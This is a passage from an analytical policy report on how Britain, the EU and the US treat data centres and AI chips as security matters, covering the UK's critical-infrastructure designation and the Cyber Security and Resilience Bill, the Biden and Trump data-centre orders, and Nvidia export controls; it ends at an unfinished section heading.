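The designation imposed no duties. The law firm CMS, in *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*, told readers to expect no immediate change in legislation. Ministers said they would intervene if an attack hit a data centre holding critical NHS data, but Computing, in *Datacentres will be classified as critical national infrastructure*, noted that it was unclear how. Eighteen months later, DSIT acknowledged that data centres still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or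 resilience.

The claim that the status would deter cyber criminals is the least convincing part of the announcement. Ransomware gangs look for victims who cannot tolerate being offline, and the government had just confirmed that data centres are such victims. Ministers later proposed a more plausible deterrent. In December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, they planned to ban critical national infrastructure providers from paying ransoms, so that criminals would gain nothing by attacking them. The Cabinet Office's examples were power stations and transport hubs, but data centres belong to the same category, so the ban would presumably cover them too. If so, it would place an obligation on data centres that the designation itself did not.

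### The legal duties that followed

The proposed duties on data centres are in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which ministers introduced in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's page on the Bill. It would add data centres to the 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, water and health services.

According to the UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the Bill would cover data centres whose computing equipment has a rated load of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs the data centre solely for its own needs. DSIT wants to regulate the sector because it is concentrated, with ten operators earning 80% of its revenue and controlling two-thirds of its live capacity.

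A small data centre can still be important. DSIT uses the 2022 heatwave as its case study, but if the trust owned the hospitals' data centres, they would probably fall below the ten-megawatt threshold, because few hospitals need nearly that much computing. The trust itself might still have duties as a health service. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists an amendment tabled by Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, that would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, treat a data centre of any size as meeting the threshold if an incident there would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or the daily functioning of society.

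Ofcom would regulate the sector. Operators would have to notify it within three months of being designated under the new rules, and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep services running. They would also have to report incidents with a significant impact and near misses that could have had one. The first notice would be due within 24 hours and a full report within three days, according to TRT World's *New law seeks to forge Britain’s digital shield*. Ofcom could inspect premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while a breach continues.

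The Bill exempts services that the intelligence agencies provide and those that handle secret or top secret data for the government. The regime therefore leaves out the data centres most obviously connected to national security and focuses on those that serve businesses and the public. The exemption makes sense if the agencies already protect these sites to a higher standard, and it keeps their details out of Ofcom's files.

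Cloud companies complain that they could face two sets of rules for one operation, because the 2018 regulations already cover cloud services. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that Microsoft has asked Parliament to exclude data centres that exist only to support another regulated service.

The Bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026. In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and rejected an alteration to one of them by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' vote record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Even after royal assent, ministers must make further regulations before the duties come into force. Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* advises operators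 to expect new codes of practice and time to prepare.

### How the European Union does it

The European Union's main cyber security law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, generally applies to organisations that work in a listed sector and are large enough, so no minister has to announce that the sector is critical. The Dutch version took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers about 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). Dutch ministries can also add individual organisations, such as the country's only provider of an essential service. Baroness Kidron wanted Ofcom to have similar discretion.

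Britain's reporting deadlines are close to the European ones, and Mondaq describes adding data centres as a way of matching NIS2. France is slower than the Netherlands. Its National Assembly approved the directive's rules at first reading on 17 November 2026 (ChannelNews, *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture*, 2026). The French bill would require an alert within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important organisations would be €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

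The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, passed alongside NIS2, covers hazards such as floods and sabotage. Under it, governments identify individual organisations as critical, but it leaves most of the duties on data centres to NIS2. An EU operator's duties therefore depend mainly on its sector and size. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but two years later it had still not imposed the corresponding duties on operators.

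### Planning rules and growth policy

In the 2024 press release, the government also welcomed a plan by the company DC01UK to spend £3.75 billion on Europe's largest data centre, in Hertfordshire. DC01UK had applied to Hertsmere Borough Council for planning permission, but the council had not yet approved the scheme. Kyle called the investment a vote of confidence in the government's plans. But the company must have prepared its application before the announcement, so the designation can hardly have caused the investment unless DC01UK knew it was coming.

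According to the press release, the Hertfordshire project would directly create over 700 local jobs and support 13,740 more across the country. In *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) describe data centres as highly automated and cite a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in Northumberland, that should create 400 permanent on-site jobs. Per pound invested, the Hertfordshire project promised more than four times as many direct jobs, although its figure may include construction work.

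The government has since changed the planning rules, according to Clark and colleagues. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Developers can also choose to have the Secretary of State decide their application instead of the council, under a procedure for nationally significant infrastructure. The government has named five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 megawatts of data centres. Developers in these zones get faster grid connections and lower energy bills.

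These advantages rest on the need for more data centres, not on their critical status. A planning inspector can therefore give a scheme substantial weight without mentioning the 2024 designation, and any influence the designation has had on planning decisions is hard to separate from that of growth policy. The designation is also a weak argument for building on any particular site. A country may depend heavily on its existing data centres without needing another one there, so objectors can accept the designation and still oppose the scheme.

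Local opposition has grown, and in October 2026 the government published a Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary set of tests on environmental standards and benefits to local people. Developers of "strategic" data centres who pass the tests get help with a faster grid connection. Developers of "exceptionally strategic" data centres may also run on-site generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait to be connected. Developers now get more immediate advantages from "strategic" status than they did from critical status.

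### Routine administration or industrial policy

Ministers can designate a sector without legislation, so Kyle did not have to win a vote, but he did need the companies' cooperation. They were enthusiastic. Bruce Owen, the British head of the data centre company Equinix, said his firm had played "an important role" in the consultation. The companies therefore helped to make the security argument as well as being an audience for it. Few other people needed persuading. Mishcon de Reya's *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* (2024) describes the decision as codifying a belief, already widely held even among the general public, that data centres are important.

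On one reading, this was securitisation by routine administration, of the kind the Paris School describes. The designation suspended no rules, but it made data centres part of security officials' daily work and allowed other powers to be attached to the category later. The strongest evidence for this reading is a set of amendments that ministers proposed in August 2026. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister would be able to order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its equipment. The order could forbid the company to discuss it, and the government would not have to tell the supplier. The Copenhagen School counts this kind of secrecy as an extraordinary measure, but ministers proposed it as an amendment to a technical bill, nearly two years after the designation.

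The designation can also be read as industrial policy presented as security policy, though this does not explain the whole record. The government's press release promised a "massive boost" in its headline and reassurance to investors in its text, and the benefits came well before any burden. But the previous government had proposed binding duties, and a ministry interested only in investment would have had little reason to give a regulator powers to enter buildings and fine their owners.

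Ministers face a harder test when growth and security conflict. In June 2026 MPs rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have required a strategy for reducing the risks of reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Such a strategy would have been awkward for a government that wants American cloud companies to invest. AI Growth Zones raise a similar difficulty. A single 500-megawatt site would equal about a quarter of Britain's present data centre capacity of roughly two gigawatts, and DSIT itself argues for regulation on the grounds that concentration makes failures worse. Losing a site used mainly to train AI models would harm fewer hospitals and banks than losing an ordinary data centre of the same size, but the zones' planning advantages are not limited to such sites.

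*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) covers a report by the Lords' National Resilience Committee, which found the Bill's scope limited and urged the government to "stop being squeamish about telling it straight to the public" about threats from Russia, China and Iran. The committee already accepted the security claim and wanted ministers to be more outspoken about it.

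The 2024 announcement therefore looks mostly like industrial policy, since it offered investors reassurance and imposed no obligations on them. The Bill looks more like routine administration, and the supplier powers come closest to securitisation in the Copenhagen sense. Foreign dependence also remains an open question. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, another Lords committee has opened an inquiry into British computing capacity that will examine what "sovereign AI" should mean for a country that relies on American companies and foreign chip factories.

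## The United States: AI data centres as a national security project

The American companies that Britain relies on for computing also stand to gain from a security argument at home. Since January 2025 Joe Biden and Donald Trump, presidents from opposing parties, have both tied AI data centres to national security. British ministers had warned of the harm if existing data centres failed, whereas Biden and Trump worried that the United States might build too few new ones, or build them too slowly, to keep its lead in AI over its rivals.

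### Biden's order of January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he argued that AI was becoming more important to military logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber security. He also argued that building it at home would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries and spare the United States from depending on other countries' infrastructure. Vice President Harris also tied large data centres to competitive advantage and national security in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025).

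The order mainly offered companies federal land. It told the defence and energy departments to each look for at least three sites to lease for a "frontier" AI data centre, meaning one able to train a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day. Officials were to announce the winning companies by the end of June 2025. Leases would set a target of starting construction by January 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027.

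In return, the companies had to secure enough new clean power to match the site's consumption hour by hour, and pay for transmission lines, environmental reviews and market-rate rent. They also had to meet standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security that covered model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Officials could limit the role of investors they distrusted and would work with the companies to assess the risks of models developed on the site.

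Biden's order made public support part of the policy, stating that AI infrastructure should not raise energy costs for consumers and "should have strong community support". Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, repeated the promise that families would bear no new costs. He evidently did not expect the security argument alone to win local support.

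### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 and issued his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He kept the argument that data centres are essential to national security but dropped most of the conditions. The order defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. A project qualifies for federal help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it "protects national security", or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. The same tests apply to projects that supply data centres with parts or power.

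A Data Center Project by definition adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, so it qualifies without showing any connection to national security. The security test can therefore affect only suppliers, such as a small transformer factory. A 40-megawatt data centre that served the armed forces would be too small to count as a Data Center Project. The president justified the programme on national security grounds, but its thresholds select projects mainly by size.

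Qualifying projects can receive loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, and they get easier environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of their major actions, which can include financing or licensing a private project. Trump told agencies to create new categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of action from detailed study. He also told them to presume that federal money covering less than half a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review. A company building a $2 billion data centre could therefore borrow $900 million from the government without the loan triggering a study, although a federal permit still might.

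Agencies must also hold a single consultation on how common construction work over the next ten years could affect endangered species, and the army must consider whether data centres need their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and rivers. The interior and energy departments are to offer sites, and the defence department may lease land on military bases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) also promotes building on polluted former industrial land.

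| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres favoured | Able to train models near the state of the art, on federal land | Over 100 MW of new load for AI, on any land |
| Power | New clean generation, matched hour by hour | Support for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable" sources |
| Who pays | The companies | The companies, with federal help available |
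| Security conditions | Standards for sites and model weights, and checks on investors | General clauses on national security and the protection of bases |
| Local people | Community support and stable energy costs as stated aims | No provision |

Trump's order therefore gives national security as a reason to build while removing most of the security rules for what companies build. America's AI Action Plan, which his administration published on the same day, puts some of them back as recommendations. The plan, held in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes technical standards for high-security data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies and could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. It also recommends keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the power and telecommunications networks that support AI.

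Another recommendation comes closer to an extraordinary measure. The Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies that gave it priority access to computing in a national emergency. In a major war, a company might then have to serve the armed forces before its commercial customers. This would be an exceptional step, though it would rest on ordinary contracts signed in advance. *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the plan is only advice to federal agencies.

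Unlike the July order, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* presents AI as an international rivalry. It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and contrasts American energy capacity, which it says has stagnated since the 1970s, with China's rapid expansion of its grid. Trump's preface, discussed in Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls technological dominance a "national security imperative". A state can survive without dominance, so this claim meets the Copenhagen School's test only if the audience also believes that coming second would put the country's existence at risk.

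### The energy emergency and the measures of 2026

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He found that inadequate energy supply was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the economy, national security and foreign policy, and he expected demand from new technology to make the shortage worse. Of the American measures, this one most resembles a textbook securitising move, because a president named an urgent threat to use powers that the law reserves for emergencies. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, so the response of one audience is also on record. Senate Democrats forced a vote in February 2025 and lost by 52 to 47.

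The emergency became more important for data centres in April 2026, when Trump issued five determinations under Section 303 of the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president buy, or help finance, goods needed for national defence that industry cannot supply in time. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026), the determinations cover grid supply chains, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum.

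Trump declared large energy projects, including site acquisition and permitting, essential to national defence in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*. A second determination, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), does the same for transformers, substations and power lines, and describes the ageing grid as a growing threat to national defence. Section 303 normally requires the president to notify Congress and limits what he can spend without its approval. Trump made the findings that the section requires, but in the same documents he waived its requirements, including the requirement to make findings.

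Neither text mentions data centres, although the Action Plan had already identified electricity supply as the main obstacle to building them. Data centre developers would benefit from new transformers and power stations, but so would factories and households. The most exceptional powers in the American record therefore support AI indirectly, and critics who call them a favour to technology companies have to argue from their likely effects.

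A further order, on 2 June 2026, dealt with AI models and cyber defence. It gives priority to defending military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) reports that the government asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with it up to 30 days before giving other partners access.

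### Why data centres still lack a sector of their own

The United States still has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with none dedicated to AI or data centres, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. In practice, some data centres come under existing sectors. For example, the March 2020 federal list of essential workers included data centre operators under information technology.

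Several groups want the status of AI data centres as critical infrastructure to be clearer. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making them a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include AI models, chips and the companies that make them. At a House hearing described in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Republican congressman Andy Ogles complained that the current framework does not settle which agency should lead the response to an attack on a data centre. In written testimony to a House committee in April, Montgomery (2026) cited China's placement of destructive tools inside American infrastructure and Iran's drone and missile strikes on data centres in its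 region.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the sectors, is moving the other way. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to identify the systems whose loss would do the most harm. He thinks data centres are "probably critical" but regards AI itself as something that critical infrastructure produces. Since July 2026, a scheme called ANCHOR-CI has let CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so an operator could gain critical infrastructure status without the creation of a new sector.

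Bureaucratic rivalry is another obstacle. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that the space industry had sought its own designation and that getting every department to agree on a lead agency was very difficult. The data centre industry also has limited reason to press for the status. It would bring free threat intelligence and help after an incident, but not the faster permits and grid connections that the presidential orders aim to provide.

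### How officials and companies came to speak of a race

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined part of the history of the Action Plan's language in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 25 speech acts about AI in the United States from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). Using 30 codes for themes such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation", they counted how often each theme appeared and which ones appeared together, then read the passages in context.

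A study of 25 texts found two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. In threat-based texts, the speaker names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In risk-based texts, the speaker describes diffuse future harms and asks for prevention through regulation. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, militarization accounted for 10.67% of codings and regulation for 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientific organisations presented AI as a danger to humanity. Two of the 25 texts treated it as an ordinary policy matter.

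Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference within government mainly to institutions, since a security commission has a different job from the White House. They also considered whether it depends on the party in power, because most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but they judged the evidence inconclusive. The later data centre orders count against that idea. In his order, Biden wrote of adversaries who might use powerful AI against the American military. Trump named adversaries in the Action Plan but not in his July order, which suggests that the type of document matters too. The study counts what speakers say, so it cannot show whether anyone believed them.

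Technology companies had been using the argument about China for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a forthcoming paper that traces this campaign. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

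The companies later applied the same argument to data centres. In its comments to the administration on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright rules on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and power plants to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

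This evidence shows that companies made the claim and had much to gain from it, but it is harder to show that they caused the policy, since defence officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supported research groups that appear in the story as advocates of restricting China. It also accepts in the article that some advocates have legitimate concerns.

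### Whether the rivalry is real

Officials and companies can point to evidence for their view. China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country would become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, took it as proof that the race was very competitive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The chief executives of several Chinese AI companies have said they are pursuing AGI.

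Critics reply that this misreads the Chinese government's aims. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also not put the country's computing power under central control, as a state-led drive for AGI would need. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a paper in *Big Data & Society*, adds that talk of an AI arms race revives older Western fears of Asian domination and makes cooperation harder to imagine.

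These objections weaken the claim of a race to AGI more than the claim of a rivalry, because two countries can compete over who uses AI best in factories and armies without racing towards a single invention. The distinction affects how much delays to data centres matter. A year lost to an environmental review could be disastrous if the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, but a year lost at one site is an ordinary business setback if the advantage goes to whoever spreads AI most widely. One of Trump's own advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration's permitting policy still reflects the urgency of a race to build it.

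### Whether the public has accepted the claim

Both presidents could issue orders without a popular vote, and the companies that would build the data centres were willing. But county and city governments decide most land use, and state commissions regulate household electricity prices and the siting of most power lines. These local and state bodies are the enabling audience for much of the programme, because a developer with federal backing can still fail to get a rezoning or a grid connection.

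Many local governments have refused or delayed projects. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of data centre investment that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, but the developer kept pursuing the site, which remained outside the city. That same month St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres.

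Even Texas, which has welcomed the industry, has limited its support. A June 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off new data centres and other very large users before households in an emergency. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals. Faster federal permits do little for developers still waiting for a state to approve a connection.

Electricity bills have done much to spread the opposition. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure generating capacity for future demand. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the extra cost to data centres, including ones not yet built, although power station closures and changes to the auction rules also raised prices. In November 2025, after a campaign dominated by electricity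 bills and data centres, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the commission that regulates power companies with Democrats.

Polling suggests that the public is divided over living near data centres. In an August 2025 survey of registered voters for the news company Heatmap, 44% said they would welcome one near their home. This is a poor measure of whether people accept the security claim, because someone can believe the United States is competing with China and still want the data centre built elsewhere. A better test is whether the claim persuades people to accept burdens they would otherwise refuse.

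By that test, it has had limited success. In January 2026 Trump said that he did not want Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centres, and Microsoft promised to cover the full cost of its own power. These ordinary political concessions restored part of what Biden's order had promised. Congress had also resisted the argument on a related question in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. Supporters had defended the ban as necessary to compete with China.

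Some supporters of data centres have responded by linking their opponents to China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a national moratorium on construction, appeared in 2026 alongside two Chinese scientists to argue for international cooperation on AI. Transformer reports that Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, then claimed that there was a coordinated Chinese propaganda push to stop Americans building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". Kelly's group receives money from Meta, which builds data centres. Even if such propaganda exists, residents whose bills have risen have their own reason to object.

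Calling opponents a security risk could also have legal consequences. After the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, more than a dozen states raised the penalties for trespassing on critical infrastructure. Each state's law lists the facilities it covers, so a new federal critical infrastructure sector would not automatically expose data centre protesters to these penalties. State legislators would have to add data centres to any law that does not already cover them, and a federal designation would give them a reason to do so.

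Developers can avoid much of this resistance by building on federal land, where counties usually have far less say. Biden's order, which first offered such land for frontier AI data centres, told officials to consider the effects on nearby communities and to favour places that wanted the data centres. Trump's order still offers federal land but omits both instructions.

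## Chip supply chains: American export controls, China's response and the Dutch order over Nexperia

Data centres need processors, and the United States began to protect its lead in them before either president issued his data centre order. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds, and in 2025 Trump began to allow some sales in return for a share of the proceeds. China responded with security measures of its own. In the autumn of 2025 the dispute spread to Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple components for cars.

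### How an advanced chip is made

Engineers use design software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Most of this software comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. A foundry, or contract chip factory, then builds the circuit in dozens of layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and other machines etch or deposit material along the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A government with authority over any of these firms can stop a rival from buying finished chips or from making its own. A ban on machines takes longer to have an effect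 than a ban on chips, but it limits a country's factories for years.

### What the United States restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, began to require licences for selling China the fastest AI chips and the machinery to make advanced ones, and said it would normally refuse them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips and claimed authority over chips that foreign companies made with American software or tools. TSMC used both, so it had to comply. Washington had less power over foreign toolmakers and had to persuade their governments to restrict sales. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own export rules in 2023.

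BIS justified the controls on mainly military grounds, saying China could use the chips to design nuclear and other weapons, and also for mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier, when he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. A government worried about weapons can allow a sale to a shopping website after checking the buyer, but one that wants the largest possible lead has reason to block any sale that helps Chinese AI.

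Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, kept making products that fell just under the limits. It sold China versions with slower links between chips until October 2023, when BIS switched to a measure called total processing performance. This is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs trained models better than would be expected from its score.

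In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set country-by-country limits on chip sales to most of the world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

### How Nvidia regained permission to sell

Trump's administration first tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even its H20 chip needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

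In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200 to China. The chip scores about the same as the H100 and more than six times as much as the H20. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to American customers, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff, which gave the government a share of the sales revenue without a direct tax on exports.

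Jensen Huang argues that selling American chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while bans push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that the sales themselves would boost China's chip industry. Huang has an obvious financial interest in the sales, and Amodei also has a stake because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers.

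Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that by May the US government had let Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD buy 272,000 AI processors between them, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent could buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military. The other three were not formally on the list when BIS approved their licences. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts all approvals at nearly 880,000 chips. It also reports that BIS cut Alibaba's request from roughly 950,000 to 75,000, so the checks did limit some sales. But three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear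 Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS had approved. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200's product family in China in the three months to late October, then stopped shipping without a public explanation.

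### Tracking chips and renting them

A licence cannot stop a buyer in another country from reselling chips to China. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Congressman Gregory Meeks said Huang had told two House committees under oath on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules. Huang did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location tracking for advanced processors.

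One proposed method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away (10 × 200 ÷ 2). If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device.

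The method can show where a chip is but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on processors that stay in Malaysia, and BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. In November 2026 it issued a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for American companies that report on them.

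BIS planned to take comments only after the rule came into force. It had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

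### When a security measure has a price

The Copenhagen School expects a threat to survival to take priority over ordinary concerns such as revenue. If Chinese forces could use H200s against the United States, a 25% payment would not make the chips less dangerous. The checks on buyers at least addressed that danger.

A government can bargain over something it believes is a threat, as rivals do in arms control when they negotiate over weapons that could destroy them. But in arms control each side gives up a weapon so that the other will too, whereas the United States gave up a restriction for money. A better defence is that officials had lowered their estimate of the danger. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line, and Kessler said controls should evolve with technology. That could justify lifting the restriction, but it does not explain why the government charged for doing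 so.

Another explanation is that the security claim gave the government something to sell, since it can charge for export permission only because the law lets it refuse exports on security grounds. Farrell and Newman's account of weaponised interdependence covers the power to deny access, and in the chip deals the government charged for access it had first denied. This explanation fits the 15% and 25% arrangements better than the November 2026 rule, from which officials offered no paid exemption.

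Congress largely accepted the original claim and did not withdraw its support, but Trump could reverse the policy without a vote. According to a House committee summary reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the Commerce Department shared its draft conditions with Nvidia, which sought edits from the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance and passed on their position. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of their edits.

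The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. Support for tighter rules grew in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of relationships, including one with a Chinese executive whom American officials link to a spy agency. China denies that she is a spy. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him.

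### China's own security case

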